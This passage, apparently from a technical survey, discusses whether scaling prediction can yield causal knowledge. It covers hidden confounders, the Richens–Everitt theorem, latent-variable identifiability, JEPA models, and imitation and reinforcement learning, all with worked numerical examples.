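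This intervention prevents generalisation because it lets the hidden variable influence X in a new way, as if a new manager began to time the advertising using private knowledge of demand. Christiansen and colleagues prove that generalisation is possible under milder sets of interventions. One kind of mild set includes at least one intervention that breaks the link between X and the hidden variable, as randomisation does. Another contains only interventions that leave the hidden variable's influence on X unchanged, such as adding a constant to X. If X also stays within its training range, it is enough for the data to identify the causal function there. Outside that range, the analyst has to assume how the function continues, for example in a straight line, because more data from within the range cannot show this.

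### Shorts, ice cream and the missing sun

In 2022 the AI researchers Robert Kirk and David Krueger turned this line of thought into an argument against scaling in particular, and their post started the online debate that produced several of the advocates' replies. Their example concerns people who wear shorts (X = 1) and buy ice cream (Y = 1) when the sun is out (Z = 1). The argument has five steps:

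1. Developers train large models to predict a fixed dataset, so the models approach P(Y|X) as it stands in the pooled data.
2. The dataset leaves out some causes. Here it records clothes and purchases but not the weather.
3. The relation between the recorded variables depends on the missing cause. In the example, 90% of people in shorts buy ice cream when it is sunny and 25% when it is not.
4. The missing cause is more common in some places than in others, so no single value of P(Y|X) is right everywhere. Data from more places only change the average.
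5. People will use these models to make decisions, and acting on the world creates conditions that the dataset does not contain.

They concluded that scaling up prediction would probably leave models "causally confused" about much of the world, and so unreliable outside their training distribution. They were less sure how much this would limit what the models can do, and left open whether further training on interaction could fix this confusion.

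The arithmetic behind the fourth step is a weighted average:

P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.9·P(Z=1|X=1) + 0.25·P(Z=0|X=1).

Suppose that 90% of the people wearing shorts in one region are in the sun, and 30% in another. The right prediction for someone in shorts is 0.835 in the sunnier region and 0.445 in the other. A model trained on equal numbers of shorts-wearers from each, with no information about which region a record came from, learns to predict 0.64, which is wrong in both. Including data from the region where people will use the model doesn't solve the problem, because the model averages those records with the others.

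Kirk and Krueger's post writes the weights as P(Z), the overall frequency of sun, instead of P(Z|X=1), the frequency among people in shorts. This simplification doesn't affect their conclusion, but it changes what the formula calculates. If sun is the only common cause, the version with P(Z) gives P(Y=1|do(X=1)), the share of people who would buy ice cream if everyone were put in shorts. Suppose the sun shines half the time in the sunnier region. A person seen in shorts then has an 83.5% chance of buying ice cream, but if everyone were put in shorts, only 57.5% would buy it, because wearing shorts doesn't affect the weather.

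The fifth step applies even to a model that only writes text, since its own output becomes part of its input. In the drug example, 74% of the patients whom doctors choose to treat are resistant to the disease, compared with 25% of the population. Suppose a model trained on these records, without the blood pressure readings that guide the doctors, writes a prescription itself. If it then continues the text as it would after a doctor's prescription, it will put the patient's probability of resistance at 74%. The probability is still 25%, because the model's own prescription is not evidence of resistance.

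One can accept this argument and still support scaling. The essay *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* agrees that a system that interacts with users needs to model P(X|do(A)), the consequences of its actions A, and that predicting a static copy of the internet trains it to model something else. It concludes that developers are probably "still in some way scaling the wrong thing", so they could instead scale systems trained to model P(X|do(A)).

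### Context can reveal the environment

The fourth step is the weakest, because a language model doesn't have to use the same P(Y|X) in every region. The preceding text may show which region an input comes from. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) made this reply precise in *Context is Environment*. They trained a next-token predictor on sequences, each drawn from a single environment, such as a city or hospital. When predicting the label for a new input, the model can also use the earlier inputs from the same environment.

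Gupta and colleagues prove that, with no context, the ideal predictor of this kind gives the pooled answer, which would be 0.64 for the ice cream. As the context from a training environment grows, the predictor's loss approaches that of a predictor made for that environment. The proof assumes that the inputs in the context eventually reveal the features of the environment that matter for the prediction. Under further assumptions about how the variables are connected, even one earlier example improves the predictions.

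Ordinary text often shows outcomes as well as inputs, which makes it quicker to infer the region. Suppose the two regions are equally likely at first, and the context describes ten people in shorts, eight of whom bought ice cream. By Bayes' rule, the probability of being in the sunnier region rises to about 93%, and the predicted probability that the next person in shorts buys ice cream rises from 0.64 to about 0.81. If only four of the ten had bought ice cream, the prediction would be about 0.45. The model can make these predictions without weather data or a region label.

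Real corpora probably meet the grouping assumption in part, since a web page usually concerns one place and time. Unfamiliar environments are harder to handle. Gupta and colleagues prove a result for new environments in a simplified setting where the inputs for each label form a bell-shaped cluster. The result covers only environments that resemble a training environment more closely than they resemble any training environment with its two labels swapped. This restriction makes sense because swapping the labels can leave the distribution of inputs unchanged, in which case no number of unlabelled inputs can reveal the swap.

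Context also corrects only the observational prediction. A model that correctly infers that it is in the sunnier region will predict 0.835, which is right for someone who chose to wear shorts but wrong for someone who was given them in an experiment. To predict 0.575, the model needs some way to determine that the wearer had no choice and that the sun causes the correlation.

### Records of experiments and complete records

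Web text does not meet the first of Pearl's conditions, that the data are purely observational, because some of it reports experiments. The hierarchy theorem allows for learning from these reports, but each experiment rules out only the mechanisms that predict a different result. A report that randomised advertising had no effect on sales would rule out model A but not B or C, which make opposite predictions about what would happen if someone forced sales up.

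Observation is sometimes enough without experiment. If no hidden cause links an action to its outcome, and the model conditions on everything recorded that influences both, then P(Y|X) and P(Y|do(X)) are equal. A complete record of chess games meets these conditions, because the next position depends on the current position and the move, whether a grandmaster or a random number generator chose the move. Much of mathematics and programming is similar. In such domains, a model can learn the effects of actions through prediction, provided the data contain the actions.

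Even if the shops in model C recorded the season, the data would not show what happens when a shop advertises out of season, because the season sets the advertising exactly and no shop ever does so. If a few shops broke this pattern, their records would show that sales out of season are high 10% of the time with or without advertising. Averaging over the two seasons would then give 0.5, the correct answer.

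Complete records are rare in the physical world. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists locality among the basic properties of a world model, meaning that an agent perceives only a limited region while everything outside keeps acting on that region as interventions would. A robot's camera doesn't show the weight of a closed box or the intentions of the person beside it. If the human operator who produced the training data knew the weight and the intentions, both influenced the operator's actions as well as the results, so they are hidden common causes for any model that learns from the video.

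### What a causal graph makes possible

Even when some causes are hidden, a causal graph can sometimes supply the information that observations lack. *Conditional Generative Models are Sufficient to Sample from Any Causal Effect* (Rahman, Jordan and Kocaoglu, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes medical reports from X-rays. A doctor looks at the X-ray, makes a diagnosis and writes a report based only on the diagnosis. The hospital, which the data do not record, affects both the artefacts in the image and the style of the report. A model trained directly on pairs of X-rays and reports would learn to predict the style from the artefacts, and might do worse in a new hospital where that link is different.

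If the graph is right, observational data still determine the effect of the image on the report:

P(r|do(x)) = Σ_s P(s|x) · Σ_x′ P(x′)·P(r|x′, s).

Ordinary generative models can sample from this formula. One model samples a diagnosis s for the X-ray x, another samples an unrelated X-ray x′ from the general distribution, and a third generates a report from s and x′. The report therefore depends on x only through the diagnosis. The artefacts in x′ carry no information about where x came from, so the reports for any given diagnosis have the mix of styles found across all hospitals.

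Rahman and colleagues generalise this into an algorithm that takes a causal graph, a dataset and a question about an intervention. It splits the question into factors, trains a conditional generative model for each factor and connects them into one network. They prove that it can sample every effect that the graph and the observational distribution determine, and that it reports failure for all others. They tested it on coloured images of digits, photographs of celebrities' faces, and chest X-rays with their reports, using diffusion models (the kind behind many image generators) for some of the factors.

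So generative models are suited to causal questions, but they lack the graph. Rahman and colleagues assume that it comes from expert knowledge together with a structure-learning algorithm, which is reasonable for three variables in a hospital but much less so for the contents of the internet. For the shop records, the answer depends heavily on the graph. The algorithm they use to answer causal questions would return 0.9 with the graph of model A and 0.5 with the graph of B or C. With a graph that allows both an effect of advertising and a hidden season, it would report failure. Recovering the hidden causes from data requires even stronger assumptions.

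### The part of the argument that survives

Each of these replies adds something to observational prediction: signs of which environment the data came from, an experiment, a complete record of the relevant causes, or a causal graph. The hierarchy theorem shows that a low loss on observational data cannot pick out the right mechanism, and none of the replies shows otherwise. If a scaled-up model predicts the effects of an intervention correctly, it must rely on one of these additions or on an inductive bias that happens to suit the case. Kirk and Krueger's stronger claim, that scaling will leave models confused about much of the world, doesn't follow from the mathematics. It depends on how often the training data lack the information needed to answer a particular question.

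When the data lack that information, models can fail completely. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), software learned to copy an expert in simulated tasks with hidden confounders. When the distribution of the hidden variables changed at run time, every method without a causal correction fell to a success rate near 0%, while the corrected versions kept significantly more of their performance. However, one corrected method also scored 0% in the mazes with a simulated humanoid. The researchers deliberately chose confounded tasks, so these results show how severe the problem can be, not how common it is. Leading language models also have trouble with hidden confounders, and extra reasoning compute did not consistently help them in the games of *CausalGame* (2026).

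## The case for models built around hidden causes

When several mechanisms explain the observations equally well, a designer can build some of the missing information into the model's structure. Researchers who do this give the model variables for hidden causes and a separate component for each mechanism. They argue that such a model will have less to relearn when the world changes.

### Separate mechanisms

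At the weather station, air pressure affects the barometer's reading through one mechanism and the chance of a storm through another. If a technician installs a barometer that reads too high, only the first mechanism changes. A model with a separate component for each mechanism would have to relearn how readings depend on pressure, but could keep what it has learned about how pressure affects storms. A model that converts readings directly into storm probabilities has no separate component for the effect of pressure on storms that it could keep.

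Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that if a model's modules correspond to physical mechanisms, many of them should behave the same way across environments. An agent in a new environment may then need to adapt only a few modules, which should take fewer examples. This argument relies on the mechanisms being independent. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) distinguishes two senses of independence: intervening on one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The argument also relies on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in distribution tend to come from changes in only a few mechanisms.

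A model that stores a distribution in the causal direction can have fewer parameters to re-estimate after a shift. Suppose a weather station records pressure X and wind strength Y in ten bands each, and pressure affects wind. A table for P(X) has 9 free numbers, and one for P(Y|X) has 90. If the station moves to a region where low pressure is more common but affects the wind in the same way, a model that stores these two tables has to re-estimate only 9 numbers. A model that stores the same joint distribution as P(Y) and P(X|Y) generally has to re-estimate all 99. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) finds that the causal model also learns faster, by a large factor, when the intervention is on the cause. But if the shift replaces P(Y|X) instead, the causal model may have to re-estimate 90 of its 99 numbers.

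The same hypothesis can also help to find the causal structure itself. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) scores each candidate graph by how many of its mechanisms must have changed between environments. In the shop example, model A (advertising raises sales) and model B (high sales lead to advertising) fitted the records equally well. Suppose A is true, and shops in a second city advertise in 80% of weeks instead of 50%. The probability of high sales given advertising stays at 0.9, so only one of A's mechanisms has changed. Both of B's mechanisms would have to change, with the frequency of high sales rising from 0.5 to 0.74 and the probability of advertising given high sales rising from 0.9 to 0.97. The score therefore favours A. It would also favour A if model C were true and a hidden season drove both variables, because a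 city where the season lasts 80% of the year would produce the same records.

All of this depends on having the right variables. Switching on a lamp changes almost every pixel in an image, but only one variable in a description of objects and light sources. Schölkopf and colleagues note that most work on causality takes the causal variables as given. They call discovering these variables from raw data "causal representation learning".

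### Richens and Everitt's theorem

A model without separate mechanisms might still become robust in other ways, but Richens and Everitt's theorem limits the possibilities because it links low regret under many shifts to knowledge of the causal model.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes some of the variables in its environment and makes a single decision. It receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received a treatment with uncertain effects. The doctor must make good decisions there without first trying out random ones.

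The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable's value from v to f(v) without regard to the other variables, and mixtures of these. A mixture picks one of several local interventions at random, with fixed probabilities. The theorem has two main assumptions:

- **The decision does not affect the environment.** More exactly, it has no effect on the variables through which the environment determines the utility. This covers classification and forecasting but not steering a robot.
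- **The best policy depends on the environment's distribution.** Otherwise the agent could follow one policy everywhere and would not need to know anything about the shift.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of this kind, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and joint distribution of all the variables that influence the utility. These include variables the agent never observes. As in the causal hierarchy theorem, "almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero.

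The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a harbour master decides whether to send out a fishing boat. Sailing earns 10 in calm weather and loses 30 in a storm, and staying in port earns nothing. An outsider who knows these payoffs and can see the decisions wants to find p, the probability of a storm when something forces the air pressure to be low.

1. Under do(pressure = low), sailing is worth 10(1 − p) − 30p = 10 − 40p. If p is 0.7, this is −18, so the boat stays in port.
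2. Under do(storm = no), sailing is worth 10, so the boat goes out.
3. Now mix the two, with probability q for the first intervention and 1 − q for the second. Sailing is worth 10 − 40pq. This falls steadily as q rises, so the best decision switches exactly once, at q = 1/(4p).
4. The outsider tries different values of q, finds the switch at about 0.357, and calculates p = 1/(4 × 0.357) = 0.7.

Repeating this with do(pressure = high) gives a second probability. If the two differ, pressure affects storms. Further interventions and mixtures recover the rest of the graph similarly.

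An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If the harbour master's choices can cost up to 0.5 in expected earnings, the switch can come anywhere that sailing is worth between −0.5 and 0.5, and the outsider's estimate of p can be wrong by up to about 0.04. A regret of 1 allows an error of about 0.08. Richens and Everitt prove that, beyond this example, the bound on the error grows linearly with regret when regret is small. Causal links weaker than the error may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that a causal model with slightly wrong probabilities is enough to find policies whose regret grows linearly with the size of the errors.

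### Agents that act, randomise or see only part of the world

The harbour master's decision does not change the weather, but most agents act on the environment that determines their success. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that have such effects, as Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) report in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for an agent that pursues many goals in one environment, without any shifts. The agent sees the environment's full state. To find the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, an outsider sets the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can commit to the action succeeding at most k times in a series of attempts, or to it succeeding more than k times. The agent's first move reveals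 its choice, and the value of k at which the choice switches reveals P. If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps and fails at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible agent, in the sense that its success rate is at least (1 − δ) times the best, the error in P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.075 when n = 101 and 0.024 when n = 1,001. It is much less useful for rare transitions. For P = 0.01 and n = 101, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than P, so an agent can be competent in this sense and know little about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals concerning only the next moment even if no useful world model can be recovered from its choices.

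These proofs assume a deterministic policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 result to agents with stochastic policies, provided δ is below one half, and to partially observed environments. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement of low regret on every goal with low average regret over a set of test goals. An agent may then do badly on a few test goals and still have approximately the right transition probabilities on average.

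Nayebi also shows that if choosing an action amounts to an intervention, we can infer from the agent's behaviour approximately what each action does, but generally not what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. When the agent sees only part of the environment, different hidden dynamics can look the same on every goal up to a given length, so low regret no longer determines the underlying transition probabilities without further assumptions. For this case, Nayebi shows instead that the agent's memory must separate histories that call for clearly different predictions.

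Agents often don't know which shift has occurred either. Yamin and colleagues consider pairs of environments in which an agent reaches the same state but needs to act differently. They prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that state with different memories in each. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, show how an agent with an explicit causal model can handle this uncertainty. The agent keeps a probability for each combination of a hidden state and a possible intervention, and updates these probabilities as observations arrive. A delivery rover could use them to work out whether its wheels or its sensors are behaving differently in a new climate. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value of a plan keeps the mathematical form that standard planning algorithms rely on.

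### Why both sides can cite the theorem

Richens and Everitt's result holds for any architecture and training method. Someone who favours built-in structure can argue that designers should provide a causal model, since a robust agent needs one. An advocate of scale can reply that a large generic network that became robust would have learned a causal model by itself. Richens and Everitt offer some support to both views, since they regard the theorem as a justification for causal representation learning but also suggest that training an agent to earn rewards in many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model.

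The theorem supports neither conclusion on its own. A model with an incentive to learn something still can't learn it if the information isn't in the training data. In Richens and Everitt's example, a classifier learns from pairs of features and labels, which do not by themselves show whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. If a classifier handled every local shift, we could infer the causal direction from its decisions. Since the data don't determine that direction, no training method can reliably produce such a classifier from them alone. This limit applies to scaling up on observational data, and also to a structured model trained on the same data unless its designer already knows the causal direction.

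In this proof, an agent "has" a causal model in the sense that an outsider could calculate the model from the agent's decisions. The proof does not show that the agent contains a separate variable for air pressure, or that anyone could find one by inspecting a neural network. It also makes a demanding assumption, that the agent can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have a less complete model.

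So the theorem doesn't settle whether built-in structure is needed in practice. It is unnecessary if generic training on the available data produces robust agents. Otherwise, it may help by supplying assumptions that the data don't provide. Finding out which is true requires direct experimental comparisons.

### Why hidden variables are hard to recover

A designer can give a model one variable for each hidden cause, but training may fill those variables with something else. Researchers have studied this problem for decades under the name independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent hidden variables z from observations x = g(z). If g is linear, *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (2024) explains, ICA can recover them up to order and scale as long as at most one is Gaussian. If g can be nonlinear, the problem has no unique solution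 without additional structure, as Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) note in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that should slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If the positions of the cup and the knife are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, one can convert each position to the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate the pair of values by 45 degrees, and convert them back. The two new variables are also independent and uniform, and since every step is reversible, a model can reproduce every image from them. But each new variable depends on the positions of both objects. When the cup and the knife are both at 0.9, the new variables are 0.965 and 0.5, and moving the cup alone changes both. If the model learned these variables, a robot that adjusted one of them to slide the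 cup would also move the knife.

Locatello and colleagues brought this problem to the attention of deep learning researchers in 2019, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They proved that no method can recover the separate hidden factors from unlabelled data without inductive bias in both the model and the data. More data of the same kind would not help, because the mixed and unmixed factors produce exactly the same distribution of observed data. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random seeds and training settings mattered more than the choice of method.

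Klindt et al. and Zheng et al. list several kinds of information that can make the solution unique. The table below illustrates four of them for a simplified case where the two positions are Gaussian with equal spread and a 45-degree rotation has mixed them.

| Extra information | With the true variables | With the mixed variables |
|---|---|---|
| An intervention moves only the cup | One variable changes | Both change |
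| In a second kitchen, the cup's position varies twice as much | They stay independent | They have a correlation of 0.6 |
| Over time, the cup's position changes more slowly than the knife's | Each variable's past predicts only itself | Each variable's past helps to predict the other |
| The cup and the knife appear in different parts of the image | Each variable affects one part | Each affects both parts |

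Each route adds an assumption or a data requirement. Interventions have to affect every variable that the model should separate, and a second kitchen helps only if the two positions vary differently there than in the first.

Causal structure can be added to a generic model instead of replacing it. Markham, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening to Learn and Compose Causally Disentangled Representations*, add a small causal module to an ordinary image model with an encoder and a decoder. The module has a separate set of weights for interventions on each concept, such as size or colour, and does not need the causal graph in advance. They prove that single interventions on every concept make the concepts identifiable in an idealised version of this model, provided the encoder represents them roughly linearly. The aim is combinatorial generalisation, such as producing large red objects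 after training on small red ones and large blue ones.

### Predicting in an abstract space

The AI researcher Yann LeCun makes a separate argument for latent variables that does not depend on causes. He argues that a model wastes capacity if it has to predict every pixel. In a video from a moving car, no model can predict how each leaf on a tree will flutter, and a driver does not need to know. A model that generates the next frame still has to account for the leaves. If a pedestrian occupies 1,000 pixels of a million-pixel frame and every pixel counts equally, the pedestrian makes up only 0.1% of what the model is trained to predict.

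LeCun's 2022 proposal, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), makes its predictions in a learned space instead. *Social-JEPA* (2026) gives the basic form of the loss:

L = ‖p(f(x_c)) − f(x_t)‖².

Here f is an encoder that turns an image or video frame into a list of numbers, x_c is the context, x_t is the target, and p predicts the target's numbers from the context's. The encoder can omit the leaves. A JEPA does not produce images or assign probabilities to them, so it is not itself a generative model.

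The loss has a trivial solution, in which the encoder gives every image the same numbers and the prediction is always perfect. LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, prevents this by pushing the encoder's outputs towards a standard Gaussian distribution. LeWorldModel (2026) uses the same method to predict the results of actions directly from pixels. Klindt and colleagues tested how well a linear classifier could predict annotated factors of an image from the outputs of several encoders. It averaged 67.7% with LeJEPA, 58.9% with an older method called DINO trained on the same images, and 65.6% with DINOv2, which had far more training data.

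Such an encoder may predict perfectly without finding the true hidden variables. *Social-JEPA* points out that any invertible linear transformation of the learned space gives the same zero loss. Klindt and colleagues prove that LeJEPA can narrow this down to a rotation or reflection. Their theorem assumes independent Gaussian hidden variables, each with correlation ρ between consecutive frames. The linear part of any learned feature then also has correlation ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³ (0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 when ρ = 0.9). LeJEPA rewards features that stay similar between frames, so the best features are purely linear, and the Gaussian constraint allows only rotations and reflections.

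They also prove that, among worlds whose independent variables evolve steadily with additive noise, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee. In their experiment with a simulated two-jointed arm, a linear function of the true joint angles explained 95% of the variance in the learned features when the angles were drawn from a Gaussian distribution, but never more than half when they came from recordings of the arm pursuing goals. The recordings violated several assumptions at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of the distribution's shape. It does show that the way an arm moves during data collection can affect how hard it is to model, even when the arm and the filming stay the same.

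Zheng and colleagues use sparsity to remove the remaining rotation. Suppose one hidden variable affects pixels 1, 2 and 3, and another affects pixels 3 and 4, for a total of five dependencies. If a rotation mixes the two variables, each mixture affects all four pixels, and the total rises to eight. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies, and Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers each variable up to its sign and position in the list. The main condition is that no two variables affect exactly the same set of observations. Lighting and camera exposure would violate this condition if both affected every pixel.

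Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, use actions instead. They prove that a JEPA-style model can separate d hidden variables if at least 2d + 1 actions affect the variables' behaviour in sufficiently different ways and the observations lose no information about the variables. In their simulations, a score for how well each learned variable matched one true variable rose from 0.86 with five kinds of action to 0.96 with fifty. When they removed some of the observations, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.53.

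### A compact space is not yet a causal one

A compact latent space holds enough information to predict what happens next. In a causal latent space, each variable corresponds to something an agent could change separately, and the model contains the mechanisms that connect the variables. Liu and colleagues found a gap between the two in a simulated control task. One existing JEPA model kept nearly all the information about the true state but mixed the factors together. A nonlinear decoder could recover 98.9% of the variance in the true state from the model's features, but the model's matching score was only 0.485.

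Mixing does no harm for some purposes. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning in a rotated space gives exactly the same plans as planning in the true one, as long as rotation leaves the objective unchanged, as it does for straight-line distance to a goal. But an instruction to move the cup and leave the knife alone treats two variables differently, so rotation does change its objective. Mixing also undermines the original argument for separate mechanisms. If someone replaces the cup with a heavier one, only the cup's mechanism changes, but in a space that mixes the cup with the knife, every mixed variable may behave differently.

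Separating the hidden variables does not show how they affect each other. Klindt and colleagues assume that the variables are independent and that each evolves without influence from the others. Zheng and colleagues make the same kind of assumption when they apply their method to a JEPA. Under these assumptions, air pressure and storms could not both be hidden variables, because one causes the other. Liu and colleagues' theory allows one variable to influence another at the next step. But even when their model matched the individual variables with a score of about 0.96, its best score for recovering the causal links between them was about 0.70, where 1 means every link is right.

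In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) similarly distinguish between a predictor, a representation and a causal model. They argue that LeJEPA does not by itself specify the causal variables, mechanisms or intervention targets that an agent needs to act. Feeding actions into a model does not automatically make its predictions causal either, since recorded actions can share an unrecorded cause with what follows them. For example, if drivers brake when they hear a siren but the recording has no sound, a model may treat braking as the cause of an ambulance's appearance.

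## The case for scaling up on actions and experiments

If observational data do not determine the effects of interventions, one remedy is to change the data rather than the model. On this view, a large network without built-in causal structure is enough if its training data include interventions or it can intervene during use.

In model C, a hidden season drives both advertising and sales at the shops. Suppose that in some weeks head office flips a coin to decide whether a shop advertises, and the records mark those weeks. A predictor trained on these records will learn that high sales follow ordinary advertising 90% of the time and coin-flip advertising 50% of the time. This requires new data but no change to the training objective. But if one week in ten is a coin-flip week and the records don't mark them, the predictor will learn a single figure of 86%, which is wrong for both kinds of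 week.

Recorded actions do not always count as experiments, because most logs are less complete than a record of chess games. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, use a linear model to calculate the prediction error when a hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. Suppose each unit of the factor adds 2 to the outcome, and choosing the action from outside shifts the factor's expected value by 0.5. The best observational predictor is then off by 1, however much data it has. If the outcome feeds into another part of the system with a multiplier of 3, the prediction there is off by 3.

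### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

A model trained only on records might still learn how to run experiments of its own. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether an agent could become a scientist by reading about earlier experiments and then investigate something new. They argue that it could in principle, if the training data show an expert who explores first and pursues a goal afterwards:

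1. The expert intervenes on every variable in turn, then uses the results to choose the best action for the goal.
2. The exploration is a fixed routine, so an agent that imitates it well can carry it out on a system it has never met.
3. After the routine, the agent's memory holds the information needed to work out the causal structure.
4. Choosing the best action now means mapping those results to an action, and imitation can teach that mapping because nothing it depends on is hidden.

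This is consistent with the hierarchy theorem, because the facts about the new system come from the agent's own interventions. The last step is the weak point, because a network could imitate the expert perfectly on the training systems and still have learned a mapping that works only on those systems.

To test this, Lampinen and colleagues simulated systems of five variables, A to E, and changed the causal graph, effect strengths and noise levels in every episode. The agent had five steps to set variables to 4 or −4 and observe the results. It was then cued to make one variable as high as possible. In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the hardest test, setting D was the best way to raise E. The network had a separate input and separate actions for each variable, so it could not treat D and E as just another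 pair.

The agent learned only by imitating the expert's recorded actions, but it earned close to the best possible reward on the new graphs. Simpler rules can also earn a good deal of reward here, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with four of them. Suppose that setting D to −4 lowered E by 6, while setting A to 4 raised it by 2. One rule repeats the action that gave the highest E, so it sets A to 4. Another picks the action that changed E the most and reverses its sign if E fell, so it sets D to 4. The other two fit regressions to the observed values and use the variable with the steepest slope, one controlling for the other variables and one not. The agent's choices matched the optimal policy significantly more closely than any of these rules.

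The agent did much worse when it could only observe the system before choosing, even on graphs of the kind it had trained on. It also generalised less well when trained on 428 graph structures instead of the 1,277 in the main experiment, and with 195 it overfitted and did poorly on new structures. Agents trained on linear systems still earned over 75% of the best possible reward on nonlinear ones. In a ten-variable version with a cue showing which five variables mattered, the agent learned to experiment on just those five, even when it had never seen those five together.

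### What explanations add

A second set of experiments used a simulated room, which the agent saw as pixels. The objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and in each episode one of these properties, hidden from the agent, determined which objects earned a reward. The agent could use a wand to make an object unique in one property, then pick it up to see whether it earned a reward. After three such trials, the agent lost the wand and had to choose among objects that were each unique in a different property. During training, the agent also had to predict short explanations, such as that shape determined the reward. Agents trained without the explanations learned and generalised less well.

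Explanations could even resolve complete confounding. In one version, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents couldn't tell from the rewards which property mattered. Lampinen and colleagues trained some agents to predict explanations about shape and others to predict explanations about texture. When a later test separated the properties, each agent tended to choose objects by the property it had been trained to explain. This supports the earlier argument that text may supply causal information missing from raw records, although here the explanations came from people who knew the answer.

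The last test used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind had trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked games in which the property that mattered was always one of the same two, and the model then had to play a game that depended on the third. It could do this when the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, but not when they showed only actions and results. The outcome was sensitive to the prompt, which Lampinen and colleagues chose from ten candidates by testing them on games about the two familiar properties. The model did far worse when texture was the property left out and the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer.

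Lampinen and colleagues expect agents that also train by acting to develop more robust causal strategies than agents that only learn passively. They leave open whether their results carry over to larger systems or ones with feedback loops. The exploration routine also needs many more interventions when variables interact. Testing 20 switches takes 20 interventions if each has a separate effect, but there are 190 pairs to try if switches can interact two at a time. Scientists often have to decide which variables exist, which the imitated expert never had to do.

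### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

Imitation can also teach a model something false about its own actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use the example of two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so in the records every opened box contains a prize. A model trained on these records, without the expert's knowledge, correctly learns to pick each box half the time. But once it has picked one, it predicts a prize with certainty, because in its data a choice of box 1 always meant that the prize was in box 1. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which leaves the probabilities of the two arrangements at one half:

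P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½.

Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. Confounding causes it, because the prize's location influenced both the expert's choice and the result.

The error can grow over repeated choices. In another of their examples, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that imitates this expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss divides the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by three. But if the model counts its own choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies those odds by six, so each losing play doubles them.

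| Losing plays in a row on machine 3 | Probability that it is best, own choices counted as evidence | Probability that it is best, own choices counted as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

In one simulated run reported by Ortega and colleagues, a model of this kind played a poor machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. In all three runs where a model treated past choices as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine.

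The language model in the drug example made the same mistake when it treated its own prescription as a doctor's. A model should treat the user's words as evidence about the world, but not its own words. Ortega and colleagues add that if developers put such output back into the training data, the next round of training will reinforce the error.

More demonstrations don't solve this, even if they include every possible sequence of actions and results, because the expert's hidden knowledge influenced all of them. One remedy is for an expert to watch the model act and say at each step what they would have done. The model then learns to predict the expert's answers from a history of its own actions and their results. The expert must be available during training. The problem is small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew, much as context can reveal which environment a text comes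 from.

Lampinen and colleagues' agents avoid self-delusion because their expert learned the causal structure through experiments that appear in the record. Its later actions therefore reveal nothing that the results had not already shown. Some text from the web also records the relevant evidence. A debugging log, for example, usually shows the tests that led to a fix. But a doctor's prescription may depend on things that nobody wrote down, so a model can imitate it less safely.

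### Reinforcement learning as a source of experiments

In reinforcement learning the agent produces its own data. An agent's choice can depend only on its history h, meaning everything it has observed and done so far, plus any randomness in its policy. A hidden cause of the outcome can affect the choice only through that history, so

P(outcome | h, action) = P(outcome | h, do(action)).

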